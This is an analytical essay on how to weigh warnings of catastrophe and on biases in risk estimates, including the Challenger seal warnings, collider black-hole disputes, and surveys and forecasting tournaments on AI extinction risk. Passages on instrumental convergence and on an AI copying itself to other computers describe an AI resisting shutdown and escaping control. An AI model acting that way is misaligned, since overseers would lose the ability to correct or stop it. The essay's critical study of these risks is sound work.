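*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, discusses a warning that managers heard and rejected. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the *Challenger* space shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the January 1986 launch, he warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that the launch should be delayed. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official said he was "appalled" and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

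Price draws several rules from cases like this. Safety experts often say things that people don't want to hear, so a listener's annoyance is no reason to doubt them. People with a stake in a project may attack the motives of its critics, and decision makers should ignore these attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention.

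These rules don't require anyone to assume that a warning is correct. Boisjoly's warning was unusually strong because he and his colleagues had designed the seals, could explain how cold would affect them, and were telling their employer something it didn't want to hear. Plaga had relevant training and specific objections, which was enough to earn a hearing, but he had no comparable experience with black holes. Price chose *Challenger* because the warning turned out to be right, so the case can't show how often such warnings are correct.

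A warning can deserve a hearing even if it is probably wrong, because a hearing is cheap. Suppose that cancelling a project would cost $5 billion and reviewing it would cost $5 million, and that a review has a one in ten chance of discovering a real danger in time. If p is the probability of disaster and L the loss in dollars, cancelling is worthwhile when

p × L > $5 billion

and a review is worthwhile when

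0.1 × p × L > $5 million

which means that p × L has to exceed only $50 million. The review is therefore worth having at a probability 100 times lower than the one that would justify cancelling the project.

### Whether suspicion justifies a verdict

Johnson goes further and says that a judge could grant an injunction on any one of his grounds, which include group pressure and self-interest. He takes no position on whether the collider should have been stopped, and he thinks the odds of disaster are slim.

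Evidence about psychology is not enough to justify stopping the collider for good. The culture at CERN may make a flaw in the safety argument more likely, but a judge would still need evidence from physics that a flaw leaves a serious chance of catastrophe.

Johnson could reply that courts shouldn't take chances with lives. He cites a 1946 case in which a railway asked a court to stop a coal company from mining in a way that might cause landslides. The appeals court sided with the railway and said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But both sides had called expert witnesses to testify about the danger itself. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid any activity that puts lives at risk, including running the railway.

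Suspicion of bias justifies an independent review. Johnson is probably right that few people without a connection to CERN could review the whole black-hole argument, but different people could check different parts. Astronomers could check the ages, masses and magnetic fields of the eight white dwarfs. Specialists in cosmic rays could check the collision rates, and a team appointed to attack the conclusion could pursue Plaga's second objection. Other physicists can also rework the analysis, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy. They used an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would trap.

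A minister is better placed than a judge to commission such a review, because she can do so before construction begins, when cancelling costs less and the scientists have less to lose. A citizen can ask whether one has been done and whether the authors answered their critics. A judge who receives the case late could order a short pause, or allow only gradual increases in the collider's energy, as Plaga proposed, while the reviewers work. If they find an error, she can ask them how much danger remains. If they find none, she should give their report more weight than the original authors' conflicts of interest, provided the reviewers were competent and free to say that the collider was unsafe.

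## Biases that have been measured in catastrophe estimates

Critics of the colliders had to infer bias from the physicists' careers and remarks. When an estimate is somebody's answer to a question, researchers can measure some biases directly by changing the question, or the people who answer it, and seeing how much the answer changes. This is better evidence than a resemblance to a textbook bias because it concerns the estimate in dispute, though it seldom shows what the right answer is.

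### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants were experts on subjects such as pandemics and artificial intelligence, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years.

For comparison, the Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample the odds of ten events, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell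 from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the answers must be wrong by a factor of 866 (the square root of 750,000) or more. A critic can fairly conclude that these people's answers are poor evidence about extinction, but not that the risk is 1 in 15 million. The list of rare events may have anchored people on tiny numbers, or the percentages may have misled them, since people mostly use percentages for things like elections and rarely think of typing 0.00001%. The true probability could lie between the two answers or outside them.

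Choosing between them requires facts about extinction. If the risk stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, about a thousand times as long as the million years or so that a typical mammal species lasts. Even if humans are hardier than other mammals, the lower answer looks too low, though this doesn't show that 5% is right.

The Institute started using odds and changed the examples at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the effect. Readers of the announcement suggested showing two groups the same examples, one with percentages and the other with odds, or using more common events, such as a die landing on five.

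It is also unclear how much a change of format would alter the experts' median estimate for extinction, which was 6%. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the new format lowered the experts' median by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, the median would fall from 6% to 0.008%.

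Some surveys don't let respondents give very low estimates. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose a number at least 10,000 times higher than their own estimate.

Survey estimates also depend on which summary statistic is reported. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A journalist could accurately report either figure as what Americans think.

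### Naming a cause

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts varied the wording of a question about catastrophic risk from AI. It asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10% and their mean 19.4%.

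Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The researchers made the same kind of error as the forecasters in Istanbul, who thought a diplomatic break more probable when the question included a reason for it. The medians make the effect look larger than it was, since the mean rose by only a fifth. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can double the median.

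Again, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer to change. The first group may have forgotten about loss of control and given too low a figure, the second may have found the story too convincing and given too high a figure, or both groups may be wrong.

### Who chooses to answer

People who agree to answer questions about a catastrophe may differ from those who don't. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, then answer again. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these aren't estimates of extinction.

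Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves for a study like theirs may be unusually worried. They invited 826 people from a database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or the researchers' professional networks.

A low response rate can hide a large error in either direction. Suppose that the 163 gave a risk an average probability of 20%, and that the 663 who didn't take part would have given it 5%. The average for all 826 would then be

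(163 × 20% + 663 × 5%) / 826 ≈ 8%

If the missing experts would have said 25%, the average would be about 24%. The researchers could test part of this by comparing the self-nominated experts with the invited ones. They could also get a random sample of non-respondents to answer a single question.

Self-selection was probably stronger at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI before the talk was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%.

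Differences in the questions may explain some of that gap. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from ranges of probability. The lowest range, "under 5%", counted as 2.5% in the averages, even for someone who thought the risk was one in a million.

Another question, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, allows a better comparison because other pollsters had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference, but it may not account for all of it, because AI had advanced since the earlier polls.

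After the event, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something true, or they may have been following a persuasive speaker. A similar event with a sceptical speaker would help separate these explanations. If newcomers there lowered their estimates by as much, their estimates would mostly reflect the views of the last speaker they had heard.

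### Unfamiliarity and low concern

Ignorance can also distort an estimate. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

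Sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments because they are unconcerned, rather than the reverse, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Field also found that the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side could use the survey to accuse the other of ignorance.

The sample was also far from random. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship programme. At the Harvard event, people's familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with the estimates they gave before the talk.

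The survey is more useful for finding claims to check. For example, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. A critic can ask them how they would turn off a system that had copied itself to other computers. Their answer would be better evidence about the risk than whether they know a technical term.

### Agreement among language models

Language models give much more uniform answers than people do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range for the AI researchers was 0% to 70%.

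Kauk doesn't think the models' answers are independent judgements, despite how closely they seem to agree. The models had probably trained on many of the same texts, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their 10% estimate also falls between the researchers' median and mean. Agreement among many models adds little evidence if they all rely on the same source, as with physicists who endorse a calculation because a colleague did.

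A simple calculation shows how little. If n estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to 241/121, or about two, independent models. The 0.5 is invented, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to fewer than ten.

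Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text it processes) to 13.2% at $16. This is harder to explain as a simple average of what people have written. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they might assess the danger more accurately. They might also have different training texts, or their developers might have trained them to discuss risk differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Kauk used only one English prompt, and the models may be as sensitive to wording as people are.

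### Experts and superforecasters

In the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts put the risk of extinction from it at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Critics can find a bias in both the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats human extinction as a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters earn their reputations on short-term questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually correct. The habit of predicting this could lead them to underestimate the likelihood of a rare disaster decades away.

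At least one of the experts' answers doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge against them, that they were just repeating the figures of Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century at 0.1%, but a reader of the Institute's announcement noted that the experts put the chance of nuclear extinction alone at 0.55%.

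People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so a person's general outlook may affect all three answers. That outlook could be a bias, such as a gloomy temperament, or a reasonable belief that applies to every catastrophe, such as one about how well governments respond to emergencies.

### What the results so far can show

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given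 a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was about two to four times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour. But a general speedup in AI research would improve all four results together, so it's safer to treat them as closer to a single piece of evidence, with a ratio of perhaps three.

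The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were much more accurate than the educated public, but individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

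Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of extinction risk, so following the best forecasters gives little guidance on which estimates to trust.

The mistakes about AI progress are still relevant to extinction, but only to part of the estimate. For AI to cause extinction, people must first build a sufficiently powerful system, and the system must then cause a disaster. A superforecaster might have reached 0.38% like this:

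20% × 1.9% = 0.38%

If the recent results persuaded her to raise the first probability to 60%, her estimate would rise to about 1.1%. Even if she became certain that someone would build such a system, her estimate would be only 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what a powerful system would do, and results from mathematics competitions are little evidence about that.

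This second part will probably be hard to settle with short-term questions. The Institute found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect the same events, their occurrence does little to show which side is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

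More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one.

### The order of the questions

Researchers can sometimes prevent a bias instead of correcting for it afterwards. Yudkowsky opens his chapter with an imaginary interview about Substance P, an explosive that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The interviewer first asks the world's leading expert how strong the signal must be, and the expert says about 4,000 terawatts. The interviewer then asks for limits. The expert is 99% sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000,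 and calls 10 terawatts impossible.

The interviewer made a mistake by asking for the best guess first, because the expert will probably anchor on 4,000 and give too narrow a range. The interviewer also relied on the expert's stated confidence without checking it. In the calibration experiments described earlier, 43% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. If the expert's range were equally unreliable, and misses were equally common on both sides, the chance of a threshold below 500 terawatts would be about 21%. A safety officer who permitted signals of up to 500 terawatts would think she was accepting a 1% risk.

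According to Yudkowsky, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study questioned experts this way. The study assessed the danger from American nuclear power stations, and many people regard it as the first major attempt at probabilistic risk assessment. His criticism is a reason to expect that the study's ranges were too narrow, but it doesn't show that the estimates were wrong.

The four-step questions in the IDEA protocol are meant to avoid both anchoring and overconfidence. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. An analyst can widen the range if their confidence is low. The procedure may reduce anchoring, but experts can still be overconfident about the range. When psychologists asked people for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, the ranges were still far too narrow.

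### Causes missing from the list

The Reactor Safety Study also used fault trees, which are diagrams that start with a failure, such as a reactor overheating, and branch into its possible causes. Analysts estimate the probability of each cause and combine the estimates, so they underestimate the total if they leave a cause out.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, is missing branches. They showed people a tree for a car that won't start and asked them to estimate the share of failures due to each branch. One group saw the full tree and attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches, so the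 second group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14%.

People had assigned most of the missing probability to the causes they could see. Similarly, when assurances were given in 1999 that no collider could make a black hole, nobody had included the possibility of extra dimensions. The finding also suggests that readers of a report listing five ways humanity could go extinct will worry too little about a sixth.

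Adding branches doesn't reliably fix the estimate, though. Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a cause more probability when it appeared as two branches instead of one. An analyst could therefore raise people's estimates just by dividing "pandemic" into ten kinds of pandemic. Someone can check garage records to find out which tree gave better answers about cars, but no such records exist for extinction. The best protection is to have several people list causes separately and then investigate any that appear on only one list.

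### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Calibration-weighted elicitation gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Suppose the virologist puts a risk at 10% and another expert at 1%. An analyst asks both for 90% ranges on ten questions with known answers. The virologist's ranges contain four of the answers, and the other expert's contain nine. If the analyst cuts the virologist's weight from a half to a fifth, the combined estimate falls from 5.5% to 2.8%, as it did when the critic persuaded a listener to discount her opinion.

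This discount is based on a particular person's mistakes, not on a general charge of overconfidence. Weighting people by their accuracy has often done better than a simple average on questions whose answers analysts could check. But using this method for catastrophes assumes that people who are reliable on those questions are also reliable about catastrophes, and the tournament provides no evidence that they are. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their extinction estimates, so weighting them by accuracy would hardly have changed the average estimate.

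The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. A median cancels many individual errors, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

### Training and rare events

Training can make forecasts more accurate. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large tournaments, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, in which five university teams competed. One team, the Good Judgment Project, found that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy scores by about 6–11%. In the older calibration experiment, feedback and explanation removed nearly half of the surprises but left far more than there should have been.

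These gains came from questions that people could score within a year or so. Very rare events give forecasters too little feedback to learn from. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance, another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance, and none of the disasters happens. The first forecaster gave this result a probability of about 37%, and the second about 90%, so 1,000 questions favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

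Common scoring rules make the problem worse. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no disaster occurs, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 in 15 million gets practically none, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by working out which number is right. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of obtaining low-probability forecasts among the topics the tournament's organisers still had to study.

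### Setting teams against each other

Another remedy is to have a red team attack an estimate while a blue team defends it, much as Ord and colleagues recommended for dangerous experiments. The tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) partly tested this, because it paid people for persuasive arguments. Experts and superforecasters argued for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

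The format may have been part of the problem. Participants who commented on the announcement said they had discussed complicated subjects in writing with mostly anonymous teammates, and often waited more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Smaller groups that talk face to face might do better, though they might also agree for the wrong reasons, such as deference to a senior member.

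A red team can be useful even if nobody changes sides, because its main job is to find errors and missing causes. An institution could measure how well the team finds errors by planting ten in a copy of the report. If the team finds seven, the institution has some basis for the 70% detection rate assumed in the earlier reviewer example. But the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and no one knows how to plant a cause that nobody has thought of. A team that finds every misplaced decimal point might still miss such a cause.

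## Bias charges in the dispute over AI catastrophe

In the forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Outside such tournaments, people often attribute the disagreement to their opponents' psychology. Those who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe say that worried people have seen too many films or are afraid of change, while those who expect one say that the doubters are in denial or have money at stake.

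### What the two sides disagree about

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, examined the reasons people give in public, using 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours. Two language models separately broke each argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, and a third model compared their versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a moral judgement. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid.

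Truong and colleagues analyzed 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and identified where the reasoning split. Of 9,182 pairs about existential risk, 40.1% split over a claim about cause and effect and 25.7% over a forecast, while moral values accounted for little of the disagreement.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and one of the optimists, argued that designers can control how AI behaves, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system adequately. Truong and colleagues trace such differences to whether people think complex systems do what their designers intend or develop behaviour that no one anticipated.

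The percentages are less reliable than one might expect from 9,182 pairs. A hundred pessimistic arguments and 92 optimistic ones would make 9,200 pairs, so each argument would appear in about a hundred pairs, and one guest who made many arguments could shift the result. The labels are also debatable. The models classed LeCun's claim that designers can control AI as a fact, though it could equally be a claim about cause and effect.

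None of the five labels covers accusations of bias. If a guest said that worried people had watched too many films, the models would have had to label this as another kind of premise or leave it out, so the study can't show how common such accusations are. It does show that both sides make many claims about AI that a critic could examine without discussing anyone's psychology.

### The accusations

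Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2023 that the fear of being destroyed by our own technology is deeply embedded in our culture and goes back to the myth of Prometheus. He thinks it "inflames destructive emotion rather than reasoned analysis". In a public debate the same year, LeCun said that people had made similar complaints about writing, the printing press, trains and computers.

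The charge that films make people worry more about AI is also common, though Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that a film with a cheerful view of AI could make people worry less. Another possible charge is status anxiety, since people who owe their position to being clever might dread machines that are cleverer.

On the other side, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drew up a list in 2018 of biases that could lead developers to underestimate the danger of their own systems. Many famous experiments in psychology had failed when other researchers repeated them, so he chose biases that seemed to have held up. They include:

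- the illusion of control, in which people expect to succeed more often than the facts warrant;
- escalation of commitment, in which a team persists with a failing plan;
- the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something because it is familiar;
- optimism bias, in which people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to their peers.

Critch had meant to publish the list in a research agenda, but a prospective co-author asked him to remove it because AI researchers might not know the psychology.

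Davies and Roy-Stang add the normalcy bias, a tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite warning signs, and the ostrich effect, a tendency to avoid bad news. These come closest to what people mean by denial. But their review lists ways people might go wrong, and they ran no experiments to test whether people do. They also say that many of the biases could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger. For example, a run of unrelated mishaps might make AI look too dangerous, and an imaginary trend might make it look too safe. They drew no general conclusion from the research on optimism and pessimism because it varied so much.

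We can ask four questions about each charge. Has anyone shown that the accused person has the bias? Is the bias more common among people whose estimates are wrong than among those whose estimates are right? In which direction does it shift estimates, and by how much? If we set the psychology aside, is there still a claim to check?

| Charge | Shown in the person? | More common in wrong estimates? | Direction and size | Claim left to check |
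|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear learned from films | Seldom | Unknown, as both sides have seen the films | Either way, size unknown | Whether AI systems behave as they do in films |
| Status anxiety | No | Unknown, as sceptical researchers have status to lose too | Up, size unknown | None |
| Fear of change | No | Unknown | Up, size unknown | Whether AI will differ from us more than future humans will |
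| Habitual alarm about new technology | No, it describes people in general | Possibly, but this needs a full record of warnings | Up, by an amount that depends on the comparison | How often such warnings were right |
| Illusion of control | Seldom, though researchers could test for it | Unknown | Down, size unknown for AI | Whether developers can contain their systems |
| Optimism bias | Seldom, though researchers could test for it | Unknown | Down, size unknown for AI | Whether a company's systems are as safe as it thinks |
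| Commercial interest | The interest is often public, but its effect on the estimate isn't | Unknown | Either way, size unknown | Whether the company's safety evidence is sound |

The charge of status anxiety is the weakest, because without the psychology it contains no argument about AI. It also can't easily explain the disagreement over AI catastrophe, since LeCun's reputation depends on his intelligence as much as Yampolskiy's does, and they reached opposite conclusions.

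### Hanson's fear of the future

Robin Hanson develops the charge about fear of change in more detail in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). He says that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually comfort themselves by dismissing it as science fiction. In his view, language models such as ChatGPT have made this harder to do, so people are frightened and want regulation.

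Hanson accuses the public of denial before ChatGPT and of fear after it. Neither accusation shows how dangerous AI is, because people would become uncomfortable whether the future they saw was truly dangerous or merely strange.

But Hanson also makes a factual argument, that human cultures can vary enormously and have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants will then have values very different from ours, even without AI, and some of us may live long enough to come into conflict with them. People who fear AI with strange values should therefore fear future humans too. He thinks a prejudice against minds made of metal explains why they don't.

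Most of the people Hanson asked said they worried far more about AI than about humans because humans would still share more of their values. He complains that they could say little about why. That is weak evidence of prejudice, since people often can't give good reasons for true beliefs.

One reader replied that he and many of his friends welcome new technology in general and fear only AI more capable than humans. If he is right, general fear of change doesn't explain their view. A psychologist could test Hanson's explanation on more people by asking whether those most worried about AI are also unusually hostile to nuclear power and genetic engineering, Hanson's examples of technologies that the public rejected out of fear. If they aren't, the explanation fails for them, but even if they are, they may still have good reasons to worry about AI.

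The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, shows how much Hanson's charge depends on facts. He reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Worried people fear AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone, or to pursue goals that would leave the future worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. Their greater fear of AI is therefore an arbitrary preference for their own group.

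The conclusion depends on the second step. If AI really is more likely to kill everyone, people who fear it more aren't prejudiced. Carlsmith points out that it is reasonable to fear someone who differs from us in that he likes murder.

Hanson supports the second step by saying that companies will design AI to fit human jobs, so it will think and act roughly as humans do, and that laws will restrain it as they restrain us. Carlsmith replies that a system can do a human job without having human values, and that laws may not protect people if AI systems hold most of the physical power. Both replies are claims about AI, and engineers can at least study the first by testing how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

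Carlsmith also questions what follows if Hanson is right about future humans. As with the inconsistent survey answers, a reader who agrees with Hanson that the two dangers are equal could worry less about AI or more about future humans.

In a later essay, *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson again blames prejudice and fear of change, but he also says that technology rarely advances in large, sudden jumps. He thinks people most fear a single AI that improves itself very quickly and overpowers everyone else. If progress usually comes in small steps that many companies can copy, no single system is likely to get so far ahead. Someone could use the history of inventions to dispute the claim that progress is gradual, without deciding whether anyone is prejudiced.

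According to a summary by AI Impacts, Hanson also said that the AI boom at the time didn't look different from earlier ones. AI has advanced so much since then that this view is hard to defend. But rapid progress can still be smooth, so these advances don't refute his claim about sudden jumps.

### Whether people overestimate new dangers

Andreessen's and LeCun's examples suggest the argument that people usually overestimate the danger of new technologies, and so are probably overestimating the danger of AI. This is a charge about people in general, and it could support a correction if people do usually overestimate such dangers and someone could say by how much.

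The usual reply is that the examples suffer from survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed some test as if they were all the cases. Writing, printing and trains are familiar because they proved safe enough to keep. We no longer cross oceans in airships filled with hydrogen, and governments have banned some pesticides. People who warned about those were right, but they aren't among the examples.

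Suppose people gave serious warnings about 100 technologies, 20 of which proved dangerous, and society abandoned 15 of those 20. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use will find that warnings were right in 5 cases out of 85, or about 6%, when the correct figure is 20%. LeCun also cited a website that collects old predictions of doom that turned out wrong or absurd. The share of correct warnings on such a list is zero, regardless of the share among all warnings.

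The reply doesn't prove that AI is dangerous or that people judge new technologies accurately. In the example, 80 of the 100 warnings were still false alarms. If a defender of the argument collected a complete list of past warnings and found that most were wrong, that record would be a reasonable starting point for an estimate about AI.

But he would have to decide which technologies to include, and this choice can settle the result. A warning that trains would suffocate their passengers is very different from a warning of human extinction. Suppose that he includes only technologies that somebody seriously thought could end humanity. None of them has. A simple formula for such cases, called Laplace's rule of succession, says that if something has happened in none of *n* cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

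1 / (n + 2)

With 98 comparable technologies, the probability for AI is 1%. With eight, perhaps including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, it is 10%. If he thinks nothing comparable has ever existed, because no earlier technology could make plans of its own, it is 50%. The 50% comes from the rule's assumption that every possible rate of disaster is equally likely, not from evidence about AI. With no cases to go on, the rule returns the average of those rates. The assumption still has a large influence when there are only eight cases.

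The anthropic shadow also distorts this record. A list of smaller disasters would avoid that problem, but those disasters would be less like the event in dispute.

The absence of a disaster also doesn't show that a warning exaggerated the risk. LeCun's example of people who said that passengers couldn't breathe on a train at 50 kilometres an hour was a definite prediction, and it was false. Many people who worry about AI give a probability instead. If ten people had each correctly given a 10% chance of ten unrelated disasters, the chance that none would happen is

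0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A critic looking back at ten safe technologies might say that all ten people had overestimated the danger, when none had. To show overestimation, the critic needs both the probabilities people stated and what happened.

Some technologies also became safe because people listened to warnings about them. In LeCun's own example, jet engines, engineers spent decades looking for faults and correcting them. Their record gives us reason to think that people can make AI safe if they do the same and have enough time, and to take reported faults seriously.

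Andreessen's first example is fire, which he admits can burn down entire cities. He argues that fire has done far more good than harm. That may also turn out to be true of AI, but it bears on whether the risk is worth taking and gives no reason to think the risk is small.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett uses a different comparison, arguing that societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily. Barnett can hardly think of one that is clearly underregulated today. If so, we might expect governments to regulate AI heavily, which could make a catastrophe less likely. This comparison is less vulnerable to survivorship bias, because a technology that regulators had stopped would count in its favour. But people may disagree about which rules are excessive, depending partly on how dangerous they think the technologies are.

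The argument from past alarms offers a rough starting point, which people should revise as they learn more about AI. It can't justify ignoring a particular argument about AI, because only very strong doubts about an argument would greatly lower an estimate like the surveyed AI researchers' 5%.

### Money, optimism and control

Andreessen's essay appeared on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, and calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". The firm invests in AI, so he has an obvious interest in persuading people that it is safe. This is a good reason not to rely on his word, but the objections to his examples would be just as strong if he had no investments.

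Critics make the same charge against high estimates. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that talk of extinction serves technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation and privacy violations. If a critic can explain an executive's statement that AI is safe as an attempt to protect sales, and a statement that it could kill everyone as advertising, then the commercial interest doesn't show whether the executive's estimate of the risk is too low or too high.

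Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry. Executives signed a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did academics and many others who don't share their interests. Even if talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

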